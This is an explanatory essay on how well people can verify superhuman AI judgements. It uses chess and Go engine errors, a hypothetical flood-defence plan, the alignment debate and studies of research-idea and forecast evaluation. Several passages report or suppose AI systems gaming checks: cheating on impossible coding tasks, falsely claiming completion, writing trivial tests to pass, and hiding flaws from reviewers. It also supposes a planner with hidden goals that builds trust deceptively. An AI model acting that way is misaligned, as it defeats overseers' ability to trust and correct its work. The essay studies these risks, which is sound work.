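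*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engines correctly evaluated 53 fortresses and variations on Penrose's position. Stockfish 15 got 57% right with 20 minutes per position. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero got only 4%, but this rose to 96% after it practised by playing against itself from those same positions, without being told the answers. After practising on some variations, it scored 88% on others, but 12% on a type of position it hadn't practised.

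Stockfish has since reached version 19 and may do better now. The old figures also don't measure how often an engine misjudges a fortress in a normal game, because Zahavy and colleagues chose positions that people had composed or collected to fool computers.

Sometimes another engine correctly evaluates a position that Stockfish misjudges. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which a version of Leela built a fortress from a lost position. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, which implies roughly a 99% chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw.

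### A Go problem from 1713

In 2019, Go engines missed many of the key moves that people had found in Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. The problem may be the hardest anyone has composed for Go. Large groups of stones race to capture each other with no room for error, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. People have spent years on it and published whole books about it without settling who wins.

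Wu trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors to see whether it could learn the problem, according to a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. About 70% of the practice games started from positions in the problem, most of them partway through a human solution or one of KataGo's own lines. KataGo received only the positions, not the moves people thought best. It took most of the week to rediscover one of the strangest moves in the human solution.

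In the best human line, Black won by three points. After training, KataGo confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found, but it also proposed new moves that would let White win by one or two points. Early human study seemed to support these moves, but KataGo still misjudged some variations badly, and no perfect solver existed to settle which side wins.

People saw things here that a superhuman engine missed, but only after far more study than a reviewer could give a single move. Training KataGo for a week then removed most of their advantage. It is unclear how much the human analysis helped KataGo, because Wu didn't run the same training without it.

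### Endgames with a known answer

A program can calculate the correct result for some Go endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, along with easier positions derived from them. In the original problems, White wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single small mistake can lose the game.

The solver relies on these boards being divided into separate areas. If ten areas each have four moves left, always played in the same order within their area, the 40 moves can be ordered in about 10^34 ways across the whole board. The solver avoids searching through these orders by calculating how much a move in each area would gain, considering each area separately, and then comparing the gains. If one move gains more than all the others, it is the best move and the solver doesn't need to search further.

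KataGo played out won positions against this solver, and it searched 500 positions per move. In the main set, it kept the win 90.8% of the time. This is consistent with a high success rate on single moves. In a separate test on the same set, KataGo chose a correct move 98.3% of the time while searching only 100 positions. At that rate, a player would make six decisions in a row without a mistake about 90% of the time.

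On the original 22 problems, KataGo chose a correct move only 74% of the time. More search didn't reliably help. In one problem, it found a winning move after searching 1,600 positions but switched to a losing one as it searched further. In another, it never gave the only winning move even a 40% chance of winning.

### Could a reviewer know in advance?

In most of these cases, a short argument that covers a huge number of possible sequences gives the correct verdict. Wang and colleagues include a hand-built Go position that shows this. Black has a row of disconnected groups and wins by joining them. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any pair. A beginner can check that this always works, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Nobody has a short argument for Problem 120, but like the rings and fortresses,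 it is a kind of position that hardly ever comes up when an engine plays against itself.

A reviewer can't rely on the engine's own numbers to recognize such a position. KataGo was most confident just before its position collapsed, and deeper search sometimes made its choice worse. An odd-looking position is weak evidence too, because many of an engine's good moves also lead to one. Professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its trouble with rings before their program did.

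A reviewer could test whether the engine contradicts itself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares a chess engine's scores for positions that should have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image, and finds inconsistencies in both Leela and Stockfish. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, a Go engine that misjudges a ring of stones may misjudge its mirror image in the same way. Wang and colleagues found a more revealing comparison by changing the colour of one stone to break the ring, which hardly affected the true score but dramatically changed KataGo's evaluation. But the reviewer would have to suspect the ring already to know which stone to change.

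Fortresses are easier to test for. If an engine rates one side seven pawns ahead, the reviewer can let it play on against itself and see whether that side makes any progress. This works less well for rings, because a copy of KataGo may never play to capture one.

People found few of these errors unaided. A trained program discovered the weakness with rings, an exact solver identified the endgame mistakes, and the analysis of problem 120 took years. People spotted the error by themselves only in the fortresses, and many of those positions were made by people who knew what confuses engines. The cases are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer would notice a new kind of error in time. But the rings and fortresses, at least, support Paul Christiano's point that a flaw is often easy to confirm once something has pointed it out.

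A reviewer who sees an error may still not trust her own judgement. A novice watching KataGo could have noticed that its ring was in danger. But if she had learned that she is nearly always wrong when she disagrees with the engine, its 99% estimate would probably have kept her quiet. AlphaGo's earlier wins made the commentators hesitate in game 4 in much the same way. Once she knows about the weakness, she can trust her own count of liberties whenever a ring appears and still defer to KataGo elsewhere.

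## Which features of games carry over to plans in the open world?

The rules of Go define exactly when a player captures a group, so a player who counts the liberties of a ring of stones can confidently overrule KataGo. Few plans outside games have rules that define outcomes this exactly.

In a hypothetical city whose river floods, the council asks an AI system for a defence plan and expects it to propose higher walls. The system instead proposes lowering a stretch of riverbank upstream, so that high water spills onto 300 hectares of farmland before it reaches the city. Like a sacrifice in chess, the plan gives something up immediately for a benefit that may come much later. The city's engineer has to decide whether to approve it.

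The worst flood the plan covers would bring 100 cubic metres of water per second more than the river can carry through the city, for 12 hours. That makes 4.3 million cubic metres, and the fields can hold six million at a depth of two metres. If the flood lasted 20 hours, the excess would be 7.2 million cubic metres and the fields would overflow. The engineer can check this arithmetic in a minute, but the plan depends on whether 12 hours is the right figure.

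### Why the plan is harder to check than a move

A chess player knows every way a piece can move, but nobody can give the engineer a complete list of what could happen to an earth bank over 50 years. Animals could burrow into it, or a later council could stop paying for repairs. If the plan leaves out something important, she has to think of it herself.

The engineer also has no exact simulator. A chess player who tries out a line on a board may misjudge the final position, but the same moves would produce that position in a game. A computer model only approximates a river, so the engineer could follow every step of a simulated flood and still get the wrong water level.

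Results are also much scarcer in the open world than in games. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task. People agree on what a good solution is, they can check one within seconds, and they can check many at once. The check also tracks quality closely and makes solutions easy to rank. Finished games of Go fit this description well, because a program can score thousands of them and the average shows which player is better. A single mid-game move doesn't fit it, which is why professionals could disagree about move 37 even though they agreed on who won.

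The flood plan doesn't fit the description even after the city has carried it out. Suppose the planner says that the defences have a 1% chance of failing in any year, but the real chance is 2%. The probability of ten years without a failure is 90% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one, so the city learns almost nothing from ten good years. In the earlier Stockfish example, the developers needed about 10,000 games to tell two possibilities apart. To reach the same standard of evidence, the city would need about 290 years without a failure. Engineers can learn faster from smaller floods and other rivers, but only if the defences behave in a big flood as they do in a small one.

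Chess players who disagree about a move still agree that checkmate wins, but a city resident and a farmer whose fields the plan would flood may agree on every forecast and still disagree about the plan. Whatever goal the council gives the planner will also leave things out. If the goal is to minimise damage within the city, the planner has no reason to avoid sending more water to a town downstream. This problem did not arise for AlphaGo, because its moves affected only the game.

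After a lost game, the players can set up the board again and look for the mistake, but if a flood defence plan fails, people may drown, and the survivors may not be able to work out which part of the plan was wrong.

Go players could later check AlphaGo's moves with KataGo, whose strength they knew from thousands of games. No AI flood planner has a record like that, so a second AI system's approval of a flood plan is weaker evidence, especially if both systems rely on the same assumptions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI systems that research the safety of later AI systems. Ten papers that reach the same conclusion are much less convincing if they all depend on one questionable idea. Likewise, ten studies that support the flood plan are little stronger evidence than one if they all depend on the same doubtful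 rainfall forecast.

The planner may also have learned to please its reviewers. AlphaGo improved through self-play by winning games and gained nothing from moves that merely looked good to commentators. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a system trains on human approval, the errors that remain are mostly ones people don't notice.

Suppose the planner's first 1,000 plans contain 100 flaws, of which the engineer notices 90. If training removes only the kinds of flaw she noticed, the next 1,000 plans will be much better, with only ten flaws, but her review will catch none of them. Training can also teach a system to hide its flaws, as in the experiment where a language model won more approval for wrong answers without becoming more accurate.

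### Where the reviewer has an advantage

In chess, someone who could judge every move perfectly could also find the best one by going through the 35 or so legal moves. But a flood plan that involves 50 decisions with ten options each has 10^50 possible versions, too many to go through, so even a perfect judge would need someone to propose a good one. Finding a plan can therefore be far harder than checking it, but that doesn't make checking it any easier for the engineer.

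A plan can come with reasons, which helps her. An engine gives a score and a line of play, whereas a plan can include an estimate that the flood will last 12 hours and the reasons for that estimate. She can compare the estimate with records of past floods. She can also split up the plan and have a hydrologist check the water levels and a lawyer check the agreements with farmers.

Splitting the work can hide a flaw in how the parts fit together. In a flood plan, a hydrologist may assume that the fields are drained when a flood begins, while a pump specialist correctly calculates that draining them takes a week. Each part is sound by itself, but the plan fails if a second storm arrives three days after the first.

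A plan can include tests as well. The city could open the fields to a moderate flood, measure how quickly they fill, and only then lower the rest of the bank. Wei notes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, as programmers do when they write test cases. The council could choose historical floods before it sees any proposals, and require every plan to cope with all of them in simulation.

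The engineer also doesn't have to decide whether the plan is the best one possible, or whether 280 hectares would have been better than 300. If the city wants protection against a certain size of flood for a certain price, any plan that provides it will do. If she can't follow the plan, she can reject it and ask for higher walls. This works only if some plan she understands is good enough.

Finally, no opponent is searching for flaws in her flood plan, so many of them will never matter. Similarly, KataGo's trouble with rings did little harm until an attacker learned to exploit it. Still, water flows over the lowest point of an embankment, so one low spot can ruin the whole defence, much as one missed reply can refute a move that seemed to win. The engineer approving changes to a computer network has less of this advantage because human attackers search for weak points.

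### The dispute over checking AI plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people can check the AI plans that matter most. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he argues that a plan people couldn't have made will rely on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all of its effects. He compares them to people in the 13th century who could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they didn't know.

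They could, however, have built the machine and felt the cool air. Testing can show that something works even when nobody understands why, but it covers only what people think to test. Twentieth-century engineers knew that their air conditioners cooled rooms, yet decades passed before scientists realised that some refrigerants damaged the ozone layer. Yudkowsky is also thinking of plans so powerful that people would have to get them right the first time.

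John Wentworth thinks hidden faults are common even in ordinary products. If he picked an object in his house at random and researched it in depth, he writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he would usually find a fault he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI. A commenter replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever ideas, not faults. Neither had counted, so their impressions are weak evidence about how common such faults are.

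In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't check such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking an idea is much easier than finding one in virtually every field of research and development. He also thinks people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before they face a plan that has to work the first time.

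Yet Christiano doesn't think checking is always easy enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he gives the difficulty of evaluating consequences as one reason training AI on human feedback could become unworkable. The two views are compatible, because checking the flood plan could take a hundredth of the skill needed to devise it and still take more skill than the engineer has.

AI systems might supply some of the missing skill. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) shares Christiano's view that people can often confirm a flaw once an AI system has pointed it out. In the flood example, an AI critic could point out the danger of a second storm, and the engineer could confirm it from the pumping rate and the weather records.

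Leike admits that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work people can't check. He says chess is easy to evaluate because you can look at who won, but doubts that people have a good way to tell which economic policies are good. The flood plan has parts of both kinds. People can measure how quickly the fields fill, but the council can't use a test to decide how to weigh the farmers' losses against the city's safety.

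Leike suggests a way to measure whether AI help works. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a real answer, show each reviewer either the original or the flawed copy, with or without AI help, and see who finds the flaw. The city could do this by changing the expected length of the flood from 12 hours to eight in some copies of the plan. In an experiment with text summaries, people who saw criticisms written by an AI system found more flaws. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and he says this affected the experiment.

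AI systems may also make mistakes that nobody would think of planting. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine a research agent that designs a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal). The agent names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the system under test what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

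They are most worried about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Science has often recovered from such errors through further experiments. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not get that chance if they discover the mistake only after someone has released a dangerous system.

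Bowkis and colleagues explain well how errors could escape notice but give little evidence of how often they do. They cite findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. People caught these failures, so the findings show that AI systems make serious errors but don't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

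How well people can judge a piece of work probably depends on what kind of evidence is available. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in the flood plan:

| How people judge the work | Carlsmith's examples | A question about the flood plan |
|---|---|---|
| By a number that should improve | How well a model predicts internet text | How fast do the pumps drain the fields? |
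| By experiments or formal proof | Physics, biology, mathematics | Will the lowered bank wash away when water pours over it? |
| By thinking and arguing | Philosophy, futurism, some political debates | Is it fair to flood the farms to protect the city? |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging the second kind of work and a weak record with the third. He is therefore fairly optimistic about checking AI research that makes testable predictions, and hopes such research will produce better ways to check the rest. This fits Christiano's experience of research and development, where people can usually test their results. But if the flood plan depends on even one vital assumption the engineer can't test, confirming everything else won't make the plan safe to approve.

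Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. If the engineer accepts a colleague's calculation partly because she knows he is trying to get it right, she is judging the process. She may not have the same reason to trust an AI planner. She could look at its record on small projects, as chess players look at an engine's rating, but she would have to assume that it plans equally well for a once-in-a-century flood. A planner with hidden goals could also do good work on the small projects to gain her trust.

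### What requiring approval costs

The city can protect itself against many of these dangers by carrying out only plans that its engineer understands and endorses. It then has to give up any good plan that she can't understand.

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Andrej Karpathy (2024) imagines that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on human approval. People would look at pairs of Go positions and say which they preferred. A neural network would learn to predict their preferences from perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the network scored highly. Karpathy expects that the result would have been much weaker than the real AlphaGo, because a position that people like isn't necessarily a winning one, and because AlphaGo would soon have found strange, bad positions that the network happened to score highly.

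But he also thinks human ratings are useful, because people can often pick the best of several answers when they couldn't write a good one themselves. An example from Go is move 40 of game 5 against Lee Sedol, which the professionals accepted as soon as they saw it. A system that needed their approval could still have played that move, and could have become stronger than they were by finding many others like it. It would probably not have played move 37 unless they had studied it for longer.

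In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose accepting this kind of limit on purpose. They describe the strategies human experts can understand as lying in a spotlight, which AlphaGo left when it played move 37. Methods such as debate are meant to widen the spotlight, whereas MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, is meant to keep the AI system inside it.

An incomprehensible plan that scores well may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in how people measure success. A strange move in Go can be a mistake, but it can't win by exploiting such a flaw, because the rules define what counts as winning. A flood planner trained on measured damage might learn to have the city put its gauges in places that stay dry, because that would improve its score.

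In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A system trained this way can learn that a strange action now leads to a large reward many steps later, even if nobody understands why. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number, a₁, and maximizes

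r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer can take weeks over this forecast, or even run a research project, but must not base it on what actually happened after the action. Suppose an unusual Go move wins 60% of the time and a normal one 55%, but the overseer expects 45% from the unusual move and 55% from the normal one. Ordinary training can discover the unusual move by playing many games, while MONA teaches the system to play the normal one.

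In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which researchers scored using those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so even a trivial program could pass. Its programs scored high on its own tests but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA, which requires approval, scored lower on its own tests but wrote much better programs.

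This experiment had just two steps, and the researchers could check the programs with good tests of their own. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to set up rewards for later steps, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's opinion of the current step. The engineer could therefore approve a plan because of a persuasive but false explanation.

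The harm done by rejecting a strange move varies a lot between positions. Rejecting move 37 would have done AlphaGo almost no harm, because KataGo rates other moves about as highly. But when Leela sacrificed its queen against Stockfish in 2025, an older version of Leela rated every other move as hopeless. If a reviewer had rejected that sacrifice, Leela would probably have lost the game.

Whether the city should approve the plan also depends on how much it could lose if the plan is bad. Suppose flooding the farmland would cost $20 million less than building higher walls if the plan is sound, but $480 million more if it has a hidden flaw. If p is the probability of a flaw, the city gains $20 million × (1 − p) − $480 million × p on average, which is positive only when p is below 4%. The engineer could therefore be 90% sure that the plan is sound and still be right to reject it. In Go, a player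 who is 90% sure that a move wins should play it unless another move has a higher chance of winning.

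## How well do experts judge open-ended plans before they are carried out?

The decision about the flood plan depends on how often the engineer is right when she feels 90% sure. To find out, someone would have to record her verdicts on many plans, carry them all out, including the ones she rejected, and measure the results. No city could afford that, but researchers have done something similar with plans for AI research, which often need only a computer and a few weeks of work.

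### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) builds on an earlier study in which experts scored ideas for better ways of prompting language models. Some ideas came from researchers and others from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The experts didn't know which were which, and they scored the AI system's ideas higher.

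For the new study, 43 researchers each chose their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. They carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spent an average of 103 hours on each, and wrote up the results in short papers. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Random assignment matters because people normally carry out only the ideas they like, which leaves no record of the good ones they turned down.

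| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones on every measure before execution, but lower on every measure afterwards. The final gap could be due to chance, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant when each idea counts once. But the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more than the human ideas' scores did. Random mistakes by the first reviewers would have affected both groups alike, so those reviewers seem to have overrated the AI ideas in particular.

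The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, some scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simpler one. They also noticed high computing requirements and missing comparisons, which hardly anyone had mentioned before.

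Six of the AI ideas also involved recruiting people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited by a plan to involve native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer of the same project criticised the lack of human judges. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. This probably explains little of the gap, since reviewers rated the code equally good and the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas.

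In this study, the ideas that experts rated highly turned out hardly any better than the rest. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With so few ideas, though, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 for the AI ideas and nearly 0.6 for the human ones, so the experts may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect.

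### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question with a more objective answer. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked experts which method had won on more benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). For each of five topics, five experts judged 6 to 12 pairs.

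The majority of the experts picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (49%), about as often as they would have by guessing. They also didn't agree much with each other. Individual experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The best expert on each topic did better, for a total of 27 correct pairs (60%), but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their results on the same pairs, so some of them were probably just lucky.

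The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. They might have done better with a week, or on easier pairs.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It picked the winner in 29 of the 45 pairs (64%). Its lead of seven over the experts could be luck, but its 77% score on the full set of 1,585 pairs is too high to be luck. The new method in a published paper usually wins and may be described more fully, so a model could score well by picking the fuller description. The trained model favoured longer descriptions only slightly.

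Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 50%. This may understate its ability, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the model as wrong if it changed its answer. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help. The version that worked gives an answer without reasons, much like an engine's score, so a reviewer can check only how accurate its past answers were.

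The trained model was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons (64%) between the unpublished ideas from Si's study and established methods, though that result could be luck too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheaper models trained for this kind of task can match or beat the leading general-purpose ones, and suggests using them to reward AI agents for good research ideas. An agent trained that way might learn to produce ideas that the predictor overrates. Karpathy expected the same problem with an AlphaGo trained on human approval.

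### Can AI forecasters do the engine's job?

A grandmaster trusts an engine partly because it has won thousands of games. AI systems that forecast world events are starting to build a comparable record, since anyone can score their predictions once the outcome is known.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 90% will average 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. Forecasters therefore do best by giving their honest estimate. Reviewers who only approve or reject plans can't be scored this way because they don't state probabilities.

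In September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time. The cup gives the most points to the entrants who stay closest to the right answer for longest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

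In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals beat a team of leading bots by 1.25 points on average, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap was too small to rule out luck, but nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute plans to collect new ones this autumn. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'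 predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the objection is reasonable.

On some questions, forecasters can see the current betting-market price, which implies a probability. When researchers showed such prices to an older model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts matched them almost perfectly. Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the prices they were shown, although the best AI system and the superforecasters came close. An engine can evaluate a position that nobody has seen before, but a forecaster that mostly repeats market prices would be little help with a new flood plan, which has no market.

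People have started asking AI forecasters about plans anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance that such infections in the US would halve by 2040. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that many people wouldn't bother with a regular nasal spray for a mild illness. A reviewer can check these reasons today but can't score the forecast until 2040.

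The forecast also doesn't show how much difference the project would make. A forecaster might accurately say that cities that lower their riverbanks are more likely to flood, simply because cities that flood often have more reason to lower them. The engineer needs to know how lowering the bank would change the risk in her own city. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. Companies already sell tools for comparing the likely results of different choices, but there is little evidence of how well they work.

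AI forecasters and human experts have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. This may work badly in a field that changes so quickly, and for a plan that no human would have thought of, because such a plan has few precedents. So AI forecasters are beginning to do for events in the next few months what engines do for game moves, but nobody has shown that they can do it for unusual plans.

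### Experts who know the problem from the inside

People can judge finished work more easily than an idea, especially if they have worked on the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper of their own. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

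Both papers received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried to find a way to detect when a model's input data differ from its training data. After a few failed attempts, it concluded that the kind of signal it was looking for didn't exist. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim with a few examples.

The reviewers had spent months on these questions and produced better work than the agents, so they were more like grandmasters reviewing a club player's move. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper that took an unfamiliar approach.

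The agents had an AI reviewer too, and it never recommended accepting either paper. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues see signs that AI systems are better at judging research than at doing it, but acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

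Before seeing the results, 12 of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, which is reasonably consistent with the two rejections. But nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, and the agents completed all the engineering.

Ordinary reviewers know less about a paper than these authors did, and their verdicts are less consistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that accepted a quarter at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers, so the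 real ones did better than chance, but not by much. Si's study used reviews to measure how the ideas turned out, so unreliable late scores may explain some of the mismatch with the early ones.

### A closer experiment

None of these studies tested how well people judge plans from a planner better than themselves. The AI ideas in Si's study turned out no better than the human ones, and the agents in Kirgis's did worse than the original authors. The studies also measured success by reviewers' opinions or by benchmarks, either of which could miss a harmful side effect.

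Research ideas are also unusually cheap to test. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the researchers and final reviewers cost about $123,000, or less than $3,000 per idea, excluding computing. But a study large enough to give a clear answer would be expensive. Researchers would need about 200 pairs of ideas to reliably distinguish a judge who picks the better idea 60% of the time from one who guesses. Carrying out all 400 ideas at 103 hours each would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work.

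A strategy game could provide many more trials. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a game in which players build up civilisations over many turns, to study AI forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like to see what difference it makes. They could test human reviewers the same way. An AI player that beats the experts would propose a plan, the experts would estimate the chance of winning with and without it, and the researchers would play out both versions many times. Freeciv is messier than chess, but it still has fixed rules and can be replayed exactly.

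Researchers could test experts' judgment in the real world by having an AI system propose ways to get more patients to turn up for their appointments. Experts would predict how well each proposal would work and what side effects it would have, and hundreds of clinics would then try proposals chosen at random, including some that the experts had rejected. The researchers would first have to establish that the AI system's proposals work better than the experts' own. They could then compare the predictions of experts working alone, an AI forecaster working alone, and the two together. The test could include only plans that are safe to try even if the experts are right to reject them, so it could not cover plans whose failure would be a disaster.
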